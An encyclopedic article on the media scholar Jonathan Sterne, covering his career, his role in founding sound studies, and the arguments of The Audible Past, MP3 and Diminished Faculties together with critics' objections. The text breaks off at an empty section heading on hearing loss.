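# Jonathan Sterne, scholar of sound and media

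## Sterne's career and the founding of sound studies

Jonathan Sterne (1970–2025) was a scholar of sound, media and technology who taught at McGill University in Montreal. He was one of the founders of sound studies, the interdisciplinary study of how history, culture and technology shape sound, hearing and listening. He died on 20 March 2025, aged 54, according to *In memoriam* (2025), a notice from CIRMMT, the Montreal music-technology research centre to which he had belonged for 12 years. His three books are *The Audible Past* (2003), on the origins of sound recording, telephony and radio; *MP3: The Meaning of a Format* (2012), a history of the audio file; and *Diminished Faculties* (2021), on impairment. He left two more unfinished, one of them about artificial intelligence and sound.

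### Posts and honours

Sterne earned a BA in humanities from the University of Minnesota in 1993, then a master's degree in speech communication (1995) and a doctorate in communications (1999) from the University of Illinois, according to *Jonathan Sterne, McGill University*, an entry in Expertise Finder's directory of academics. He taught at the University of Pittsburgh from 1999 to 2004 and then moved to McGill, where he became a full professor in 2013 and James McGill Professor of Culture and Technology in 2014. His colleagues Straw and Ross recall in *Professor Jonathan Sterne* that he also chaired their department, Art History and Communication Studies.

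Sterne learned his approach at Illinois. Communication departments in the United States often lean towards social science or applied work. Sterne told the podcast host Gummo Clare, in the *Transcript of Gummo Clare interview of Jonathan Sterne* (2022), that he was lucky to find teachers and classmates who wanted to think about culture and power instead. Those are the concerns of cultural studies, which examines how power works in ordinary things like pop songs and shopping. Sterne applied this approach to machines, treating the telephone and the phonograph as products of a culture and asking why people had come to want them when they did.

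Most of Sterne's honours came late. He spent 2010–11 at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, according to CASBS's *Jonathan Sterne*. The Royal Society of Canada made him a fellow in 2022, according to McGill University's *Jonathan Sterne*. In April 2024 he won a Guggenheim Fellowship, one of 188 that year across 52 fields, as CIRMMT (2024) announced. The Guggenheim Foundation's *Meet Our 2024 Fellows* (2024) lists him under "Film, Video, & New Media Studies" and has no heading for sound studies.

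Sterne's last fellowship was at the Harvard Radcliffe Institute, which accepted 3.3 per cent of applicants for 2024–25 (*Tracy Slatyer named 2024-25 Harvard Radcliffe Institute Fellow*, 2024). He arrived in September with half-finished drafts of two books, *The Sound of AI* and *Tuning Time*. He wrote on his website that he did not expect to leave with two full books and that his plan was "simply to show up and write in the mornings" (Sterne, *Fall 2024*, 2024). The residency would have run until May. McGill expects both books to appear posthumously. Mara Mills, a historian of disability and technology, is the co-author of *Tuning Time*.

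### Where sound studies came from

The ethnomusicologist Benjamin Tausig (2025) notes in *Keep it Weird* that writers often trace sound studies to the sound ecologists of the 1960s. The best known of them is the Canadian composer R. Murray Schafer, who popularized the word "soundscape" and started the World Soundscape Project at Simon Fraser University. A soundscape is everything audible in a place, considered as an environment. Later scholars kept the idea that the noise of a street or a harbour deserves study as much as a symphony does.

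They were less keen on the nostalgic streak in soundscape research, its sense that modern noise had spoiled something. In his introduction to the anthology *The Sound Studies Reader*, Sterne (2012) warns against imagining that present changes disrupt an older, more organic world of sound. Londoners were already complaining about new noises in the seventeenth century. Sterne also told Clare that *The Audible Past* pushed back against a group of writers in which he included Schafer and the media theorists Marshall McLuhan and Walter Ong. The soundscape tradition was thus a real influence, but in good part as something to argue against.

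Historians of technology brought a different habit, asking how a device or building got its shape and who had a say in it. Emily Thompson's *The Soundscape of Modernity* (2002) applied this approach to architectural acoustics in early twentieth-century America, and challenged historians of architecture to listen to buildings as well as look at them. Trevor Pinch and Frank Trocco's *Analog Days* (2002) applied it to the Moog synthesizer. Communication scholars brought an interest in who owns the media channels, who listens, and what kind of public the listeners form. Sterne trained in communication studies, and Tausig argues that this let him ask questions about mediation, and about the cultural role of the human ear in it, that earlier work on sound had mostly skipped.

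### How the *Reader* defines the field

*The Sound Studies Reader* has 45 chapters in six parts. The chapters include Frantz Fanon on radio in the Algerian war, Roland Barthes on the singing voice, and Mara Mills on hearing aids. Sterne started with more than 100 candidates. In his introduction, he describes sound studies as an "interdisciplinary ferment in the human sciences" that starts from sound or arrives at it, then narrows this definition with five conditions.

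Sterne places the field in the humanities and social sciences and defines it by its approach as much as its subject. Its practitioners treat sound as a problem that no single discipline owns, examine their own basic concepts, and recognize that they have joined a long-running conversation. Their work must also involve critique, in a broad sense of the word. Work without critique may be good art, engineering or science "about sound", but Sterne does not count it as sound studies. He intends the distinction to describe work, not grade it, and admits that some of his own selections do not meet his definition.

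Sterne's demand for self-examination applies, for example, to how scholars of sound use psychoacoustics, the quantitative study of how people perceive sound. Engineers have drawn on it for almost every major audio technology of the twentieth century, and scholars will want to use its results too. But Sterne thinks scholars shouldn't just write "this is how your ear works," because that sentence assumes that the ear is the same in all times and places. He argues that they must also treat psychoacoustic knowledge as having a history.

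Scholars disagree about how to define "sound." In *The Audible Past*, Sterne argued that whether a vibration counts as sound depends on what some creature, whether a person or a squirrel, can hear, and not on anything in the vibration itself. Sound therefore changes as hearing changes. By 2012 he was presenting rival views alongside his own. Steve Goodman starts from vibration and considers the listener later. Michele Friedner and Stefan Helmreich also prefer vibration, because it gives sound studies common ground with deaf studies, which a definition based on hearing does not. Sterne does not settle the dispute, but he insists that anyone who writes something substantial about sound takes a side, at least implicitly.

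In a review of *The Sound Studies Reader*, Carlo Nardi welcomes the book and expects it to become a benchmark, but worries that it lacks a consistent standard of evidence. His example is Alexander Weheliye's chapter on processed voices in Black popular music, which bases part of its argument on the singer Roger Troutman's use of the vocoder. In the examples given, Troutman used a talk box, a different device with a different sound. Nardi grants that the error does not invalidate Weheliye's thesis, but is bothered that nobody seems to know whether it should count against it.

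Sterne holds that no method is best in advance and that scholars should choose a method to suit their question. That is sensible, but it does not fully answer Nardi's complaint, which is about what happens after the method is chosen. The complaint is more serious because Sterne requires work in sound studies to be critical, and critics of a technology need to get the technology right.

### Was Sterne a founder?

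In their tributes, Straw and Ross call *The Audible Past* "field-defining", Holmes (2025), in *Obituary*, uses the same word for the *Reader*, and Tausig calls Sterne "an architect of sound studies". These are memorial pieces by colleagues, a former student and an admirer, so praise is to be expected. But Nardi also called *The Audible Past* groundbreaking in a review written while Sterne was alive, so the high opinion is not limited to memorials.

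The publication dates make it hard to name a single founder of sound studies. Thompson's book, Pinch and Trocco's book and the essay behind Weheliye's chapter all came out in 2002, a year before *The Audible Past*. Michael Bull, who studies how people use portable music players in cities, published *The Auditory Culture Reader* with Les Back in 2003, nine years before Sterne's anthology. Pinch and Karin Bijsterveld edited a special journal issue with "Sound Studies" in its title, and later the *Oxford Handbook of Sound Studies*. Sterne was not attached to the name. He explains in a note that he had used "sound studies" in research and teaching for over a decade, and preferred it to "auditory culture" and the other candidates largely because it rolls off the tongue.

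Other scholars also helped found sound studies, in areas where Sterne did not work. Weheliye examined how electronically altered voices affect ideas of the human that had long excluded Black people. Ana María Ochoa Gautier wrote about what she calls the aural public sphere in Latin America and the role of folklore studies in it. *The Audible Past* is a history of the modern West, and Sterne concedes that the *Reader* has "a heavy North American bias", which he attributes partly to gaps in his own knowledge and partly to translation, permissions and the cost of space. A history of the field's founding that centred on Sterne alone would repeat that bias.

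Sterne wrote that it would be "both wrong and insulting" to credit his generation with inventing the academic study of sound, and even sillier for any one scholar to claim to have done so. He preferred the sociologist Robert Merton's observation that simultaneous discovery is normal in science because people who face similar problems reach similar answers. Many scholars who began studying sound around the 1990s told him that they had arrived at university with some practical knowledge of sound and found that academic theory had trouble dealing with it.

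Unlike the others, Sterne gave people terms they could use in their own work, and he described the field in a book that teachers could assign. Tausig picks out two terms from *The Audible Past*: the "audiovisual litany", a list of supposedly natural contrasts between hearing and seeing, and "audile technique", a learned and specialised way of listening. Tausig judges the first to be practically axiomatic in the field now. He credits the early-2000s group as a whole with winning sound studies attention across the disciplines, and calls *The Audible Past* perhaps the most important single book in that effort. This record supports calling Sterne one of the field's founders, but not its sole founder.

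### Methods, teaching and academic labour

Sterne called himself "militantly agnostic on research methods" and told people to "use what works", according to McGill University's departmental profile, *Jonathan Sterne*. He worked in archives, conducted long interviews and did participant observation, taking part in the settings he studied. An early article, from 1997, is an ethnographic study of the background music in the Mall of America. During Quebec's 2012 student strike over tuition fees, when protesters banged pots and pans, he wrote about the sound of the protests while they were still going on.

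He was also a musician and sought out people to play with in Montreal. In the *Reader* he compares a good scholarly imagination for sound to good musicianship, because both satisfy some expectations and frustrate others. Playing also gave him the kind of practical knowledge that, by his account, had pushed his whole generation towards the study of sound.

Sterne did much to build the field through his teaching. The media historian Michele Hilmes once joked that the study of sound is "always emerging, never emerged", and because it has few departments of its own, it spreads mainly through people. Sterne rebuilt McGill's large introductory course in communication studies and taught it for several years. He won the university's top teaching prize for full professors, in 2016 according to the profile and in 2017 according to Straw and Ross. Holmes, who wrote her doctorate with him, remembers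 that at a conference panel in 2015 he passed an audience question to her as "the expert in the room". He also published with his students, before and after they graduated.

Sterne also wrote about academic working conditions. In 2011 he put out a call for papers on academic labour in communication studies, citing the growing share of professors on insecure contracts and universities' reliance on badly paid part-timers and graduate students. He edited the collection that followed in 2013. The subject bears on sound studies too, since according to a note in the *Reader*, a new field's survival depends on practical matters, including space, money, fair working conditions and academic freedom.

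### Signal processing and format

During the Stanford year Sterne began interviewing people about signal processing, which he continued to study for the rest of his life. Signal processing is any technical alteration of a sound or image signal, such as changing its loudness, tone or size. Examples include guitar distortion pedals and Auto-Tune, software that corrects off-key singing. Sterne studied Auto-Tune through patents, interviews, operating protocols and tuning standards, according to the summary of a talk in MIT CMS/W's *jonathan sterne*. *Tuning Time* traces the practices of changing a recording's speed and changing its pitch, from blind readers in the 1930s to present-day music software.

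A format is the set of rules by which a medium stores and plays its contents. The same song can be stored on a compact disc or in an MP3 file. Both are digital recordings, but their formats differ in how much of the sound they keep and which machines can play them. Sterne thought these rules, which listeners rarely think about, deserved histories of their own, and he called this approach "format theory". The media critic Geert Lovink (2025), in a farewell that reprinted an older interview with Sterne, suggested Skype, Android, the .zip file and email protocols as further candidates.

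## How hearing acquired a history: The Audible Past and MP3

Sterne presents format theory in his second book, but it grew out of a complaint in his first that histories of recorded sound usually start with the machine. In these histories, Alexander Graham Bell calls for his assistant Watson over a wire in 1876, Thomas Edison hears his own words played back from a cylinder soon afterwards, and people hear differently from then on. In *The Audible Past*, Sterne (2003) asks where the machines came from. Inventors had the basic parts of a phonograph for some time before anyone built one, so mechanics alone cannot explain when it was invented.

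Sterne answers that people in Europe and North America had already changed how they understood and practised hearing. He places the change between about 1750 and 1925 and calls it the "Ensoniment", a counterpart to the Enlightenment. Earlier philosophers had mostly thought about sound through a single example, either the voice or music. Nineteenth-century physicists and physiologists treated sound as vibration, with speech and music as two cases among many, and hearing as a bodily mechanism they could isolate and measure. After that, it made sense to build a machine that would take in any sound.

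### The audiovisual litany

Sterne first had to address a rival account, in which the modern West moved from a culture of the ear to a culture of the eye. That account rests on what Sterne calls the audiovisual litany, a list of eleven contrasts between hearing and seeing.

| Hearing | Seeing |
|---|---|
| takes in every direction | points one way |
| immerses the hearer | gives the viewer a perspective |
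| receives what comes to it | goes out to its object |
| concerns insides | concerns surfaces |
| needs contact with the world | needs distance from the world |
| puts a person inside an event | gives a view of the event |
| leans towards the subjective | leans towards the objective |
| leads into the living world | leads towards atrophy and death |
| belongs to feeling | belongs to intellect |
| works mainly in time | works mainly in space |
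| draws a person into the world | takes a person out of it |

Some of these descriptions are inaccurate. Light travels to the eye much as sound travels to the ear, so seeing does not go out to its object. Hearing tells people plenty about surfaces, as when fingernails scrape a chalkboard or footsteps sound in a concrete hallway. It is also spatial, and Sterne cites the philosopher Don Ihde on how much people can learn about shape and texture by ear. The Jesuit scholar Walter Ong held that sound is special because it exists only as it dies away. Sterne answers that this is true of any event, including visible ones such as a wave of the hand. It therefore does not make hearing more a sense of time than sight is.

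The contrasts about direction, immersion, contact and being inside an event have a different flaw because they treat hearing and listening as the same thing. Sterne thinks this may be the litany's biggest error. Sound may surround a person who merely hears, but listening is directed. People have to learn it, and they can learn to listen with as much detachment as they look. The same objection applies to associating feeling with the ear and intellect with the eye. Sterne's historical evidence for this comes from doctors and telegraph operators, whose jobs required them to reason from what they heard.

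The last and strangest item is the claim that hearing gives life and seeing leads towards death. Sterne traces it to the Christian distinction between the living spirit, which saves and is associated with hearing, and the dead letter, which damns. He finds the idea in the Gospel of John and in Augustine, and before them in Plato's *Phaedrus*. Many scholars cite Ong's *Orality and Literacy* as a neutral account of the psychology of sound, but in earlier work Ong had described the move from oral to written culture as "a certain silencing of God".

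A religious origin does not make an idea false, and Ong had a reply: "Faith or no, we must all deal with the same data." Sterne's argument therefore depends more on the counterexamples than on the genealogy. The music historian Esteban Buch (2007), in *Le passé audible*, a long French review, found this part of the book unsatisfying for another reason. He pointed out that the litany assigns all speech to hearing, yet the Socratic dialogues, a model of reasoning, began as talk, and the monotheistic religions rest on written scriptures. Buch also noted that Sterne had promised an essay on the theology of sound and not delivered it. The essay came out in 2011, according to *Essays*, the list on Sterne's website, Sterneworks.

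Sterne sees no scientific basis for the assumption that one sense gains only when another loses, and he wants to drop it. He does not want to invert the litany either, as he thinks Jacques Derrida does by preferring writing to speech.

### Learning to listen

Sterne adapted the idea of audile technique from the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who pointed out that people learn even to walk and swim from their society. A listener with audile technique separates hearing from the other senses, focuses on some sounds and ignores the rest, and treats those sounds as signs of something out of sight.

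The French physician René Laennec wrote the first great manual of medical listening. By his own account, he was examining a woman in 1816 whose heart he could not assess by touch or by tapping her chest. He rolled a quire of paper into a tube, put one end to her chest and heard the heartbeat more clearly than he ever had with his bare ear. The historian Jacalyn Duffin could find no record of the case, and dates the start of Laennec's research to early 1817. His 1819 treatise explained in more than 700 pages why doctors should listen through a stethoscope, how to do it and what the sounds meant.

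Before the stethoscope, doctors relied heavily on what patients told them. With it, they could listen to the lungs and heart and study the inside of a living body without waiting for an autopsy. Buch points out more mundane motives in Sterne's account. Middle-class doctors disliked putting an ear to a labourer's skin, and the tube spared women an embarrassing contact. Not every doctor became the expert listener described in textbooks, and Sterne concedes that many American doctors were still poorly trained at the end of the century.

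The telegraph is the better evidence because its operators chose to work by ear, against the inventor's wishes. Samuel Morse designed it to be read, with a stylus that pressed dots and dashes into a strip of paper. Operators soon found that they could follow the message from the noise of the stylus and ignore the strip. James Leonard, an operator in Kentucky, had stopped using the paper by June 1849, and in 1855 he took down 55 words a minute. Morse's company fought the practice at first and got laws passed against it.

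The company gave in because listening was faster. On the line from Buffalo to Milwaukee, operators could take three messages by ear in the time they needed to read two, and they made fewer mistakes. By the end of the 1860s most American operators worked by sound, though offices kept the printing machines for messages that needed a record. A visitor to the Cleveland office marvelled that the staff could do all their business by ear in a room full of clicking instruments.

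Sterne argues that people who ignore tape hiss and listen to the music are using the same skill as doctors listening through stethoscopes. By 1925, the Brandes company could advertise headphones that shut out room noise and assume that its customers knew how to listen this way. Sterne bases the connection partly on pictures of early phonograph users, who look a lot like doctors with stethoscopes because they have tubes in their ears. The resemblance is suggestive, but it does not show that one group learned from the other.

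### A machine with a human ear

In 1874, two years before the telephone, Bell and the ear specialist Clarence Blake built an ear phonautograph by fixing part of a dead person's ear to a wooden frame. When someone spoke into the mouthpiece, the eardrum vibrated and moved the small bones behind it. A piece of straw attached to the bones traced the vibrations on smoked glass.

The device was a variation on the phonautograph, which Léon Scott, a French typesetter, invented in 1857. According to *Writing sound*, a study in the Science Museum's journal, Scott set out to copy the structure of the ear and tried goldbeater's skin (a membrane from an ox's gut) for the eardrum and boxwood for the bones. Bell and Blake used a real ear instead.

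Many earlier inventors had tried to reproduce sound by building talking heads, which imitated the mouth. A mechanical mouth makes only the sounds it was designed to make, whereas an eardrum responds to whatever sound reaches it. Sterne calls machines that work like the eardrum "tympanic", after its anatomical name. Every microphone and loudspeaker still uses this principle. A thin surface vibrates as the machine turns sound into something else, usually an electric current, or turns the current back into sound.

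Bell wanted deaf pupils to see the traces of their own speech and adjust their voices until the traces matched a hearing person's. Sterne does not present this as simple kindness, because Bell opposed deaf culture and marriages between deaf people, and wanted deaf people to pass as hearing. The teaching plan failed, but Bell learned from the device that a very thin membrane could move comparatively heavy bones, and so might move a piece of iron in a telephone.

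Bell said that this machine gave him the clue to the telephone's form. Literal copying of the ear did not last. In 1878 Watson wrote to Blake that a telephone with a real eardrum worked but was "the poorest of the lot". First Sounds' *The Night of the Listening Dead* adds that Bell got the idea from Blake, who owed it to the Viennese ear specialist Adam Politzer. Politzer had already attached glass threads to the bones of preserved ears and recorded their movements. This makes Bell less original, but it strengthens Sterne's case because the idea was part of ear medicine before it reached Bell.

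### Why a recording is not a copy

Sterne argues that sound reproduction creates the original as well as the copy, whereas most people would say that a recording copies a sound that already existed. Performers had to develop new techniques to make sounds suitable for recording. A singer in a radio studio sings to the microphone, and without the radio network that performance would not exist, or not in the same form. The soundscape composer R. Murray Schafer called the splitting of a sound from its source "schizophonia", but Sterne denies that there was a whole, untouched original to split.

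Sterne's evidence includes the sociologist Sarah Thornton's finding that people began to speak of "live" music only in the 1950s, when musicians' unions in Britain and the United States campaigned to protect their members' work. Advertisers had already taught the public to compare singers with their recordings. The Victor company ran an advertisement headed "Which Is Which?" in 1908, and it was still promising a truly human voice in the 1920s, when its phonographs were very different. Sterne observes that every period since 1878 has had its own version of perfect fidelity.

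The communication scholars Eric Rothenbuhler and John Durham Peters argue that an unbroken physical chain links an analogue record to the original performance, and that digital recording breaks this chain by turning sound into numbers. Sterne accepts the causal link but replies that the original performance was itself made for recording.

Buch's more practical complaint is that Sterne explains why listeners trust recordings but says little about how the recordings differ in sound. Listeners in 1920 may have trusted their records as much as audiophiles trust theirs, but engineers can measure the differences between what the two groups heard in hertz and decibels. Sterne's argument also suits studio recordings better than those made with a hidden microphone or of birdsong, where nobody is performing for the recording.

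### From telephone research to the MP3

In *MP3* (2012), Sterne goes back to the hearing research that the telephone industry began in the 1910s, some 80 years before the format existed. His theme is compression, the effort to make a message take up less room. He told FACT (*This interview has been compressed*, 2012) that compression is why "records spin, tape and film spools, letters fold".

The telephone company AT&T had a strong reason to study the limits of hearing, because sending less of each signal let it fit more calls on the same wires. In a review of *MP3*, the media scholar Nabeel Zuberi explains Sterne's account of how AT&T's researchers measured hearing and worked out which frequencies a telephone signal could do without. Sterne calls the difference between the sound a system could deliver and the sound it needs to deliver "surplus definition". He calls the value a company gains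 by not sending the surplus "perceptual capital", and the whole practice of using research on the limits of the senses to economize on signals "perceptual technics".

In one such study in 1929, the Princeton psychologists Ernest Wever and Charles Bray removed parts of the brains of living cats and wired the animals into a telephone system, so that a cat's ear served as the transmitter. Hazlitt's *Stray Data Into Song* notes that other scientists later disproved their specific findings. Sterne is interested in the assumption behind the experiment, that an ear and a telephone are similar enough to be parts of one circuit.

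Claude Shannon of Bell Labs contributed another idea in 1948 when he introduced lossless compression, which removes only redundant data. According to Times Higher Education's review of *MP3*, Sterne draws a parallel between psychoacoustics, which studied hearing apart from what sounds mean, and information theory, which studied transmission apart from what messages mean.

Perceptual coding goes further than Shannon's method because it discards part of the actual sound. It depends on masking, the tendency of one sound to make another inaudible. The physicist Alfred Mayer reported in 1894 that a low tone could hide a higher one. By the 1970s, Zuberi explains, scientists had realized that they did not need to eliminate noise if they could mask it with other sounds.

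An MP3 encoder cuts music into short frames and splits each frame into frequency bands. For each band, it uses a model of hearing to estimate how much noise the rest of the music would hide, then stores the band as roughly as that estimate allows. This adds noise, but if the model is right, the listener does not notice. The encoder gives few or no bits to sounds that the model predicts nobody will hear.

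The saving is easy to work out for a four-minute song:

- A CD stores 44,100 samples a second, at 16 bits each, in two channels. That is 1,411,200 bits a second, or about 42 MB for 240 seconds.
- A common MP3 uses 128,000 bits a second, or about 3.8 MB for the same song.

The MP3 is about one-eleventh the size of the CD version. Each MP3 frame covers 1,152 samples per channel, or about 26 milliseconds of sound, which takes up 36,864 bits on the CD and about 3,340 in the MP3. Some of the reduction comes from lossless compression, but most of it depends on the model of hearing.

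### The listening tests and the listener they assumed

The Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG), an international standards body, asked for proposals for an audio standard in December 1988 and received 14. The two leading systems were MUSICAM, backed by Philips and Panasonic, and ASPEC, backed by AT&T, Thomson, France Télécom and the German research institute Fraunhofer. MPEG accommodated both groups by dividing its standard into layers. Layer 2 came from MUSICAM, while Layer 3, which drew on ASPEC and compressed the sound more, became the MP3. Sterne treats the division as political as well as technical, since the companies sold to different markets and had different needs.

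MPEG also held listening tests in 1990 and 1991 to have people judge the results. The tests measured how annoying listeners found the sound, according to New Books Network's *Jonathan Sterne, MP3*. A listener can notice a change without being annoyed by it. Zuberi reports Sterne's main criticism, that the tests looked neutral but had the tastes of engineers built into them. Someone had to choose the music and decide what good sound was. One choice was Suzanne Vega's unaccompanied song "Tom's Diner", which the engineer Karlheinz Brandenburg played repeatedly as he refined his encoder. Sterne uses a story about Vega's visit to the laboratory to show how differently engineers and other people can listen.

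Sterne infers from this that every MP3 contains a theory of its listener. He told Clare that he was interested in the mathematical model of the gaps in an average person's hearing, and in how it got into the format. Whiki's *Sterne 2012* transcribes a passage in which he describes this imagined listener as at least as "telephonic" as digital. The engineers treated the listener as universal, though they had built the model from particular people, equipment and music.

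Several industries shared the profits. Telephone companies gained first, by saving on their lines. In the 1990s and 2000s, computer and electronics makers led the way in online music while record companies hesitated. Unauthorized copying helped, and Zuberi is persuaded by Sterne's argument that piracy has often supported legal markets as well as undercutting them. Sterne therefore doubts that free file-sharing threatened capitalism, though Zuberi preferred to wait and see. Steve Waksman, quoted on the publisher's page for Sterne's *MP3*, calls the book a "needed corrective" to techno-optimism about the format.

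### Objections to the two books

Buch's most surprising observation is that Sterne's 450-page history of recorded sound contains almost nothing about music. Sterne doesn't mention that portable gramophones and standard 78-rpm discs helped to spread new dances between the wars, or that Columbia advertised the first complete set of Beethoven's symphonies in 1927. His defence is that his thesis treats music as one kind of sound among many. Buch partly accepts this, and sees the omission as a challenge to musicologists who had long neglected recording. But it deprives Sterne of evidence, since people bought most of these machines to hear music.

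Buch also objects that Sterne ignores philosophers such as Arthur Danto and Noël Carroll, who deny that the sense organs themselves change over historical time. Sterne does say that bodies change, and gives the example of loud machinery damaging people's high-frequency hearing, a subject he returned to in *Diminished Faculties*. But audile technique does not depend on changes in the ear; telegraph operators, for example, acquired it through practice.

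The Western focus is a more serious problem. Gavin Steingo and Jim Sykes edited *Remapping Sound Studies* (2019) to move the field's attention towards the global South. Sterne had admitted in 2003 that his archive was mostly American, with an East Coast bias, and that it favoured a small white, male, middle-class elite. He defended the choice because these people left the most documents about listening, but wrote that scholars would have to write other histories to test his conclusions.

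That defence works for the origins of the telephone, because Bell and Blake belonged to the elite he studied. It works less well for modern listening in general, even within the United States. Daniel Cavicchi (2013), in *Musical Encounters and Acts of Audiencing*, cites Shane White and Graham White's argument that enslaved people heard meanings in everyday sounds that white overseers missed. Cavicchi himself studies concertgoers before the Civil War, such as Nathan Beekley, a Philadelphia clerk who went to hear music several nights a week in 1849. He argues that histories centred on the phonograph have obscured such listeners. Their example supports Sterne's claim that listening changed before the machines arrived, but also shows that doctors and telegraph operators were only part of the change.

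*MP3* may overstate how much the format's model of hearing mattered to culture. People swapped MP3s because the files were small and easy to copy, and any encoder that shrank songs as much might have had the same effect. Sterne's best reply is that the model made the files small. Lossless compression typically saves only about half, which would have left a four-minute song at around 20 MB when storage was expensive and connections were slow. Sterne and Dylan Mulvin also applied perceptual technics to American colour television in 2014, so the idea is useful beyond one audio format.

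Still, this shows only that the format needed some model of hearing. To show that the particular listener in the model mattered, Sterne would need evidence that people would have listened or shared differently if the encoder had been tuned to different listeners and music. The closest evidence in Zuberi's account is the work of electronic musicians and DJs who have made the MP3's own sound part of their music.

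## Impairment, voice and technology: Diminished Faculties

Engineers designed the MP3 around an average ear. In *Diminished Faculties: A Political Phenomenology of Impairment*, Sterne wrote about people whose bodies differ from what designers and philosophers expect, starting with himself. In November 2009 he woke from surgery with a paralysed vocal cord, because thyroid cancer had destroyed the nerve that moves it. The book deals in turn with speaking, hearing and fatigue.

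### The body that phenomenology assumes

Phenomenology is the branch of philosophy that studies experience from the first person. Phenomenologists have often drawn general conclusions about perception from simple acts, such as looking at a table or picking up a hammer. Sterne objected that they take a working body for granted. He told Clare that Maurice Merleau-Ponty's *Phenomenology of Perception* is full of remarks about what "I can" and "I can't" do. In *Queer Phenomenology*, Sara Ahmed answered Martin Heidegger's discussion of a hammer by asking what happens if the hammer is too heavy for her. Sterne thought that even this question comes from someone who knows her own limits.

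Sterne came to phenomenology reluctantly. He told Hagood in *Voices Pt. 3* that he used to "hate-read" it because it was mostly white men in a room generalizing from their own experience. He meant to write an attack on it until a lunch companion told him that he was doing phenomenology himself.

Sterne's "impairment phenomenology" begins with a person who does not fully know what their body can do, or even what has happened to it. The book opens on an operating table, where the surgeon has woken Sterne to see whether he can breathe unaided. He can't, and he is put back under anesthesia. The scene came back to Sterne in his sleep and he could not be certain of it, so he warns readers that he is an unreliable narrator.

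This doubt also explains his dislike of disability simulations, such as wearing a blindfold to learn what blindness is like. According to extracts from the opening chapter in MetaFilter's *you are asked to believe them. But I am an unreliable narrator* (2021), he thinks these exercises make people too sure of what they have learned. Someone who lives with an impairment has many different experiences of it. He similarly criticized disability studies, telling Nieminen (2023) in *Jonathan Sterne on his book, Diminished Faculties* that scholars in the field reject the idea of a self-sufficient person, yet often write as if disabled people had direct access to their own experience.

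### The dork-o-phone

Sterne drew on his blog and notes from the time of his treatment for the book. One story is about a dance party soon after his first operation, when he could barely make himself heard. He brought index cards with small talk written on them. He had assumed that he was the only impaired person in the room, but it was a 40th birthday party and many guests couldn't read the cards without their glasses.

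He wore a portable voice amplifier, which he named the "dork-o-phone", for teaching and small seminars. Sterne (2019), in *Ballad of the dork-o-phone*, describes it as a transistor radio without the radio. It hung round his neck in a vinyl pouch, with a microphone on his head, and cost about $300. Holding a menu in front of it caused shrieking feedback, which in one restaurant silenced about a hundred people. It also let him talk in a direction he wasn't facing, as when he held it up to a friend's ear at a loud sporting event and kept watching the game.

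At a house party in 2011, a guest pointed at the voice amplifier on Sterne's chest and asked what the fuck it was. Sterne said it was glasses for his vocal cords, and within minutes they were chatting normally. His voice came from both his mouth and his chest, but listeners soon merged the two, much as cinema audiences hear dialogue coming from an actor's lips when the loudspeaker is somewhere else. When he gave a talk about sound without explaining the amplifier, people took it for a philosophical statement about the voice.

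Sterne argued that the device seems odd for social reasons. Sellers advertise similar amplifiers with pictures of teachers, tour guides and exercise instructors, and nobody finds it strange that these people wear them. As a wearable audio device it might belong with earbuds and MP3 players, but people class it with crutches and insulin pumps, Sterne observes in a passage quoted by Dayal (2022) in *Diminished Faculties*. He drew on the designer Graham Pullin, who had pointed out that hearing aid makers give little thought to the hearing aid's case, though its owner handles it every day.

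### Impairment and disability

Many disability scholars use the "social model", which holds that surroundings disable people. Someone who can't climb stairs is less disabled in a building with a lift. Critics reply that pain, for example, is real whatever the surroundings. Sterne accepted both points, but thought that scholars had tended to treat impairment as a plain biological fact underlying disability. He argued that culture shapes impairment too, without making it any less physical.

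Sterne defines impairment as "a productive distortion of an ability", which may be real or imagined (quoted in Napolitano and Pellino's 2026 review, titled *Diminished Faculties*). In the closing guide of his book *Diminished Faculties*, published in French as *À mon corps défaillant* (2026), he adds that people experience a limit as an impairment when they can compare it with something beyond it, such as an official norm or a memory of what the body used to do. Nobody feels impaired for being unable to hear a bat's highest calls, but Sterne could compare his voice with the one he had before surgery.

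Sterne took part of his idea of impairment from telephone engineers, who began to speak of "transmission impairments" in the early twentieth century. They assumed every line would be imperfect, measured how far it fell short, and decided how much impairment they could tolerate.

Unlike impairment, disability is also a legal status and an identity. Governments decide who qualifies, and people may claim the label, refuse it or have no choice about it. A 50-year-old who has lost some high-frequency hearing after decades of loud concerts has an impairment compared with their hearing at 20. But this person hears as well as many of their friends, and may never ask for help or think of themselves as disabled. If they later struggle to follow meetings in an echoing office, the room, the employer and the law will all affect whether the loss becomes a disability.

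Sterne's terms do not draw a sharp boundary, and he did not think there was one. He might not seem disabled in ordinary conversation, but asking for things, such as a stool to sit on while lecturing, marked him as disabled.

### What a voice reveals

Sterne used the term "ideology of vocal ability" for the belief that a voice expresses an inner self that controls it, and that having a voice therefore means having power. He combined Tobin Siebers's idea of an "ideology of ability", the preference for ability over disability, with Jacques Derrida's criticism of philosophers for treating speech as the direct presence of a mind.

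*…and this is my voice* describes an audio work that Sterne made from recordings of his voice during 30 radiation treatments in May and June 2010. On his way into the hospital each day, he recorded himself saying the date, the number of treatments left and the words "and this is my voice". He expected to hear a steady decline, but his voice got better and worse from day to day. He reports that the sound reflected the state of his body and had no correlation at all with his mood or intentions. The recordings are thin evidence that his voice didn't reflect his mood, because he said nearly the same sentence every time, which left little room for expression, and the essay describes no measure of mood. They do show that a voice can change a great deal for reasons unrelated to the speaker's feelings.

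His examples of listeners' mistakes are stronger. People often assume that someone with cerebral palsy has an intellectual impairment, partly because of how they speak. Designers of speech devices long focused on clear words and neglected pitch, so listeners tend to hear the users as emotionally flat. In these cases the belief does practical harm, because people misjudge the speaker and designers build devices that encourage the mistake.

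The third chapter is a guide to an imaginary exhibition of artworks about voices. Sterne told Clare that he chose this form after failing to find an argument to tie the works together. Nina Katchadourian's *Talking Popcorn* has a microphone inside a popcorn machine, and software that interprets the pops as Morse code and reads the resulting words aloud. After the machine burned up, Katchadourian asked psychologists and cryptographers to interpret its last words. Another work, Hodan Youssouf's *Masques*, is a deaf music video in which Sterne saw her hands as performing the vocal line.

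The popcorn shows that people can hear a speaker where there is none. Listeners may still learn something about a person from their voice, and Sterne's argument doesn't depend on denying this. He also objected to political talk of "giving voice" to people, and cited the political theorist Wendy Brown's suggestion that power may be what makes people speak. This objection is less convincing, because campaigners who demand a voice usually mean influence, which people can also exercise in writing or in sign.

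### Hearing loss as a normal impairment

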